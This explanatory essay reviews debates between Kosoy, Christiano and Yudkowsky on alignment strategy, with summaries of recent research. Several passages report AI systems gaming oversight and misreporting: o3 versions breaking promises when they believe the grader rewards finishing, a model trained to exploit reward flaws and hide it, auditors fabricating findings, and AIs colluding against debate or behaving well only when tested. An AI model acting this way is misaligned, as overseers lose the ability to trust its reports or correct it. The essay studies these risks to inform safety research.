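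Kosoy thinks the few lines might still be enough, or that the AI could attack through a flaw in the computer system it runs on. She also doubts that people can divide the work of building an AI defense system in this way. Factored cognition is modeled on formal proof, and she thinks most reasoning is unlike formal proof.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows what the method needs:

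1. Let a = 2m and b = 2n, where m and n are whole numbers.
2. Then a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. And 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. So a + b is twice a whole number, which makes it even.

Someone who sees only lines 2 and 3 can confirm that line 3 follows from line 2 by ordinary algebra, without knowing what the proof is for. Different people can check different steps, and if every step is correct, the whole proof is correct.

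Suppose an AI submits a 300-page argument that its successor is safe. The early chapters introduce "settled" goals through examples of models whose behaviour persisted through further training. On page 200, the AI writes that the successor's goal is settled, so more training will not change it. An overseer who sees only that step can't judge it, because the meaning of "settled" depends on the earlier examples and on how closely the successor resembles them. Kosoy argues that a complex informal argument can require its readers to learn a new way of reasoning as they go, which they can't do from a fragment.

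Bowkis and colleagues also warn that the conclusion of a safety case can be badly wrong even when every part is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose a reader of all ten still sees a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The risk is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%. That is about fifty times higher, and a reviewer who checked the papers one by one would not notice.

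They conclude that existing methods of scalable oversight, which aim to help people supervise AI on work they can't easily judge, have no good way to combine evidence of this kind. Splitting up a task may still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. They also discuss training AI on easier tasks and predicting how it will behave on harder ones. They cite Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the understanding this would require. Gaining that understanding is itself a hard problem in alignment research.

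Debate uses one AI to find faults in another's work. Yudkowsky expects AIs to cooperate with each other against such checks. Christiano replies in point 24 that developers needn't rely on the AIs' incentives, because they can use training to select an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Yudkowsky is right only if the AIs want to cooperate and this selection also fails.

Kosoy answers that an AI might compete properly in almost every debate and then behave differently at a critical moment, for example by persuading someone to release a dangerous AI. Training could correct the behaviour afterwards, but by then it would be too late. Her objection matters less for everyday research, where a bad result usually just wastes time and later experiments may expose it. It is much more serious if people use debate to decide whether to release a powerful system.

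### Imitation and latent knowledge

Developers who can't specify what good alignment research is could instead train AI to imitate people who do it. Many proposals that Kosoy associates with prosaic alignment rely on imitation. Christiano writes in point 20 that progress in language models has led him to give about a 50% chance that imitating human thought will be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. He also notes that there are options between copying each step of human reasoning and training only for results.

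Kosoy objects that imitation wastes effort on irrelevant detail. A language model learns by predicting text, and its penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gives the British and American spellings of "colour" a probability of one half each, its penalty is one bit whichever one the writer uses. The penalty is the same if it gives one half to each of two factual answers. Training therefore rewards the model as much for learning the writer's spelling as for learning the fact. If writers often get the fact wrong, training even rewards the model for repeating their mistake.

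An AI designed to do a task well could ignore the spelling, so Kosoy expects it to need far fewer resources than one that must do the same task by imitating people. Developers can start with imitation and then train the model by reward, as they already did when she wrote. But she points out that the result is no longer a simulation of a human, so they lose the safety that imitation was supposed to provide. Developers have since made much more use of training by reward. According to Newsroom America, it has driven AI's gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. This supports Kosoy's doubts about pure imitation, although current models still begin by learning from human text.

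Yudkowsky has a different objection to imitation. In the comments on Christiano's post, he agreed that it can produce powerful systems, but he worries that a sufficiently powerful one will have its own goals and imitate people only as a means to them. Christiano replied that language models seemed to pursue goals because they were imitating people who pursue goals. Kosoy expected this to change before AI could infer features of the human brain from its wider knowledge of the world, but could not name a concrete milestone that would show the change was near.

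She suspects Christiano started the ELK project partly because he doubted whether imitation can compete. If it can't, people will have to rely on AI that knows things they don't. Suppose an AI runs a laboratory and has learned that a sensor is faulty, while the readings look normal to its human overseers. They could train it to answer questions by rewarding the answers they believe are correct. But the rules "report what you know" and "say what a human would believe" would earn the same reward whenever the overseers are right. The rules differ only when the overseers are mistaken, which is when they need the AI's knowledge. If the overseers reward their own mistakes during training, the second rule scores higher. Christiano adds that an AI may already have a model of human judgement that it can reuse, which would make the second rule easier to learn.

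At the end of 2023, Kosoy wrote that, as far as she knew, ELK had not produced a complete solution even by Christiano's standards. Part of the project tries to formalize heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without fully proving it. She doubts this approach because she thinks that, like factored cognition, it treats ordinary reasoning too much like formal proof. She still called it exceptionally good compared with most technical alignment research, and worth trying even though it would probably fail. AI agents may not be able to make it succeed soon. When Chen and colleagues chose problems for their agents in 2026, they gave ELK as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise.

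## Can experiments solve alignment without a theory first?

Problems like ELK are hard to hand over to AI because nobody has a good measure of success, so people will have to learn what they can from imperfect experiments. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. In point 1 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. He thinks having to get the first critical try right doesn't make the science much harder, but makes the problem vastly harder for institutions because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds AGI.

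Christiano's list of agreements with Yudkowsky is more cautious. He expects people to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning for the biggest questions, because companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. He also writes that if the problem turns out to be severe and appears quickly, people would be much better off starting with a plan that looks workable on paper.

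Kosoy agrees that experiments can be valuable, but says they are especially valuable to researchers who have a solid theory for interpreting and extrapolating the results. She thinks alignment has no such theory. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three successive models lie in 8%, 4% and 2% of tests. One researcher expects the next model to lie 1% of the time. Another thinks each model was better than the last at recognizing tests, and that the newest one lies more than ever outside them. Both explanations fit the data, and repeating the tests on a fourth model wouldn't show which is right.

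### Goals that nobody specified

Kosoy has two main reasons for doubting that experiments alone will be enough. One is mesa-optimization, in which training produces an AI that pursues a goal its designers never specified. An AI does better at any task if it can model the world, use that model to plan, and revise its plans as results come in, so training can produce an AI that does all this. But training scores only the AI's performance on the task. Christiano accepts that an AI with some other goal would still have reason to perform well during training, and it might behave differently afterwards.

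*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right. Moving the coin is enough to expose this mistake. Kosoy worries about an AI that understands its situation well enough to notice when someone has moved the coin to test it.

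Kosoy thinks the danger grows as developers rely more on brute force and less on principled design. If they understood how agents work, they could build one around a goal they know how to specify. Without that understanding, they may use flawed algorithms that become powerful only when they happen to produce an agent. She admits that even with a theory of agents, developers would still have to specify a goal good enough for an AI defense system.

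Her theoretical example is Christiano's observation about the universal prior, an idealized starting point for prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs might describe universes with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict correctly for a while and then change their predictions to influence whoever relied on them. Kosoy interprets this as mesa-optimization. She thinks a kind of agent she designed in her research arguably avoids it, because the agent's prior doesn't give its own point of view a special place.

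### How far can anyone extrapolate?

Kosoy's other reason is that nobody understands how deep learning generalizes, meaning how a trained network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers don't know what properties the data and training objective need for a network to generalize well, or what determines how many examples it needs. Alignment researchers tend to reason about this mathematically using ideas from Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that uses the universal prior. Deep learning must be doing something else, since even simple bounded versions of Solomonoff induction would take too much computation. Solomonoff induction also doesn't explain grokking, in which a network that has memorized its examples suddenly starts to get new ones right, or adversarial examples, in which tiny changes to an input cause large errors.

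Christiano largely agrees. In point 8 he calls Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalization too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal about generalization beforehand, but mostly don't have the answers yet. Kosoy quotes this admission to support her own case. She expects researchers to learn some of the answers while building more powerful systems, but worries that they won't learn enough in time unless they stop building them.

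Theory has made some progress since. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory that training by reward should move from simple strategies that do badly to complex ones that do well. Experiments in a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between squares, confirmed this and showed that the changes came in sudden steps. Large language models are very different from gridworld agents, but if they learn the same way, their behaviour early in training may be a poor guide to what they do later.

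### Breeding friendly AI

Yudkowsky often compares training to natural selection, which shaped humans to leave descendants but didn't make them care about that above everything else. Christiano answers in point 18 that animal breeding is a better analogy, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would probably turn out that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans of each generation ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. An early commenter who agreed with almost all of his post was "pretty uncertain" about this thought experiment.

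Kosoy accepts that developers can shape training in principle, but says that without a theory they don't have great tools for this. She adds that the people in the breeding programme might learn to game whatever measure of friendliness the breeders used. Breeders would also have an advantage over AI developers, because friendly humans already exist and aligned superhuman AI does not.

Biologists do have a theory of breeding, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI. The Price equation describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form it is

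Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is reproductive success, a bar marks an average and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two things vary together. For AI training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are flattering, and that flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the share of flattering answers by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This happens even if the flattery itself earns nothing and merely tends to accompany good answers.

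*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models, using traits that were correlated with an answer's quality but had no effect on its reward. As the equation predicts, positively correlated traits spread and negatively correlated traits declined. A trait that appeared in none of the model's answers could not spread or decline.

That last result supports Kosoy's point about friendly humans, because selection can't spread a trait that is absent. But breeders have produced dogs unlike any wolf by accumulating small variations. Christiano could say that each new AI needs to be only a little more capable than the last aligned one, so some suitable variants may always be available. That is an empirical question, and neither analogy can settle it.

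### Experiments on deception

Christiano's claim in point 16 that people can study deception in advance has held up well. In 2025, four teams at Anthropic investigated a model that colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a copy of the model for others to practise on, write that methods from the investigation informed later audits of real products. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive, and it is harder to find out what ordinary training produces.

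Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training by reward. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two usually agree, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which one the model is following. Stating a conflict between them in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognize it as a test.

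The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained two copies, each on a different set of invented documents written like news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

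| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Testing only the late copy that believed its grader rewarded honesty would have shown it keeping its word 91% of the time. The invented example of the three models has the same problem, but here a cleverer experiment did separate the explanations. The gap also tended to grow during training across 14 coding tests, which mostly involved harmless choices such as which style of quotation mark to use.

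The o3 versions in the experiment had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Kosoy's argument about mesa-optimization is mainly about the second kind. Højmark and colleagues warn that training may not remove either kind, because it could teach the model more about what its graders reward.

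In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after training by reward, and reported that the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that training by reward won't always have this effect.

A theory might explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, including those where a task-specific trick fails. If this is right, it weakens the case for training on a wider range of situations, a standard remedy for bad generalization.

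Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, goes further by developing a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and testing it on real training runs. The paper says that discussion of this question currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) similarly complains that poor concepts for describing language models are holding back alignment science.

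Kosoy had said much the same about the lack of theory, but these researchers are building a theory from experiments on existing systems, as Christiano hoped. Their work helps explain which traits spread during training, but it doesn't yet show what a far more capable system will do when it no longer expects to be graded.

### Two ways to proceed

Before the end of 2023, Kosoy published a follow-up, *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, in which she called her review's treatment of the wider approach behind prosaic alignment "too sloppy". By a metastrategy she means a general way of arriving at a solution, as opposed to a particular technical idea such as value learning. She favours what she calls the conservative metastrategy:

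1. Stop as much work on AI capabilities outside this process as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of agents until it supports alignment proposals with high confidence, leaving results that would help capabilities until as late as possible.
3. Design experiments that would do little harm if the theory were wrong.
4. If they reveal problems, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, run gradually more ambitious tests until it is time to deploy an AI defense system.

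She contrasts this with the incrementalist metastrategy, which she attributes to supporters of prosaic alignment and to the more safety-conscious people at the leading AI companies:

1. Find an advance in capability by any means, including trial and error.
2. Find a way to align the new system, preferably one that will also work for later systems.
3. Check the result with experiments and interpretability tools.
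4. If it fails, go back to step 2.
5. Deploy an AI defense system if current capabilities allow it.
6. Go back to step 1.

Kosoy objects that a discovery made in step 1 can leak before anyone has finished step 2, and less careful developers can then build on it. Theoretical results can leak too, but turning them into a dangerous system usually takes more work. She thinks AI companies publish too much and have weak security, and that nondisclosure agreements are hard to enforce once employees leave.

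Her objection about measurement concerns step 3. A company might count a system as aligned when it behaves well enough to sell, but an AI could cooperate only while people had power over it. Kosoy thinks that before developers complete even one round of the process, they need tools that can detect any unintended motive and some way of knowing that the tools work.

Automated auditing shows how difficult this is. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With their first scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including some models with no hidden behaviours. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for quality, against 68.0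 for a much larger model, and rarely raised false alarms. But Rosu and Wang cite a benchmark on which the auditing systems that companies use largely failed against models built to resist them.

Interpretability could offer a more direct check, but the largest teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what they write. These priorities may well be right for catching misbehaviour now, but they make it less likely that the tools Kosoy asks for will exist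 soon.

She also objects that progress may be unpredictable. A new idea could make existing alignment methods useless, leaving developers stuck at step 2 while the idea leaks. It could also open a wide gap between the most capable AI and the most capable aligned AI. The strength of this objection depends on who is right about sudden jumps.

Kosoy doubts that the companies follow even the incrementalist plan, because they moved on to the next advance while their models still hallucinated and users could still bypass the models' restrictions.

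### Does caution require mathematics?

One commenter on the follow-up thought Kosoy had conflated taking longer with relying on mathematics. Machine learning, computer science and psychology all use mathematics without depending on provable statements of their problems, and the commenter saw no evidence that alignment needs more. The commenter also doubted that anyone could derive human values from atoms in a form a programmer could use.

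People could stop building more capable systems and spend the time experimenting on the ones they have. Kosoy allows for this when she writes that researchers are far from exhausting what they can learn from theory and from "experimenting-on-already-known-algorithms". Her reply to people who think her kind of theory is impossible is that a competent civilization would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. This is a good argument for funding the attempt, but a weaker argument for delaying all other work until it is finished.

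Kosoy's own attempt at a theory is the learning-theoretic agenda. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to define this exactly in mathematics and work out what follows. She starts from the classical theory of learning by reward and from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, and looks for what they leave out. One of her additions, infra-Bayesianism, deals with an agent whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the real world. The agent uses sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst case within them.

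The theory has to cover humans as well as machines, because Kosoy may want to use it to define how an AI should learn what people value. It doesn't yet cover deep learning, since nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. She hopes someone will find one and that she can then add it to her theory. At the end of 2023 she wrote that there was "a long way to go" on step 2. If companies build transformative AI with deep learning before her theory covers it, the theory may barely apply to the systems that matter most.

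### The case for stopping

Kosoy's call to stop advancing capabilities follows from her argument that unknowns mostly hurt when the target is narrow. She told Petillo she thinks this target is narrow because human values, such as love, friendship and a particular sense of beauty, came from accidents of evolution on one planet, and most possible minds would not share them. Trial and error tends to lead toward capable agents, because capability helps with almost any goal, but nothing similar draws an AI toward human values.

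In point 26, Christiano says he doesn't think "surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Eliezer is looking for", and that Yudkowsky lacks an accurate picture of what successful plans look like. Kosoy argues that if no available plan is reasonably cautious, people comparing the plans should say so openly.

These positions are compatible. Christiano describes how people usually succeed at hard things, by adapting as they go, while Kosoy asks how much risk is acceptable in the process. Humanity could survive without a detailed plan and still have taken a terrible gamble. Christiano's doubts about stopping people from building powerful AI are more practical, because he thinks it would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

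MIRI turned to policy because it thought too little time remained to develop a theory. Kosoy told Petillo that successful regulation would only provide more time, and that the most important use of that time is to develop theoretical foundations. She thought AI that threatens human survival was still several decades away. Her plan needs much of that time, and she may not have it if AI research keeps accelerating.

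### Should people augment themselves first?

Yudkowsky would use the time to augment human intelligence instead. When Kosoy asked how people with augmented intelligence would solve alignment, he said they could do it however they liked, once they stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. Any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". One reader called this answer "coy for the sake of being coy".

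Kosoy thinks that greatly increasing the intelligence of adults is probably harder than aligning AI, and that genetic methods, though more feasible, would take too long. She also thinks augmentation might be unsafe. The brain is like a huge undocumented program, and changes that make people much more intelligent might also alter their values in ways that are hard to detect, especially since the augmented people would have reasons to hide the change. Finally, she believes the necessary experiments on humans are illegal in most countries.

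Some commenters agreed about the danger. One argued that ordinary humans aren't aligned either, and that society can rely on them only because no individual is much more capable than the police. Another thought Yudkowsky had reinvented a worse version of OpenAI's plan to leave alignment research to future AIs, since society would accept much stricter control over AIs than over people. Others replied that the plans are quite different, because humans already care about each other to some extent and modest changes to the brain might preserve that, while a language model may produce kind words without caring at all.

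Kosoy still sees human augmentation as having one clear advantage over incrementalism, in that it doesn't advance AI. She suggests people might work on augmentation alongside the theory.
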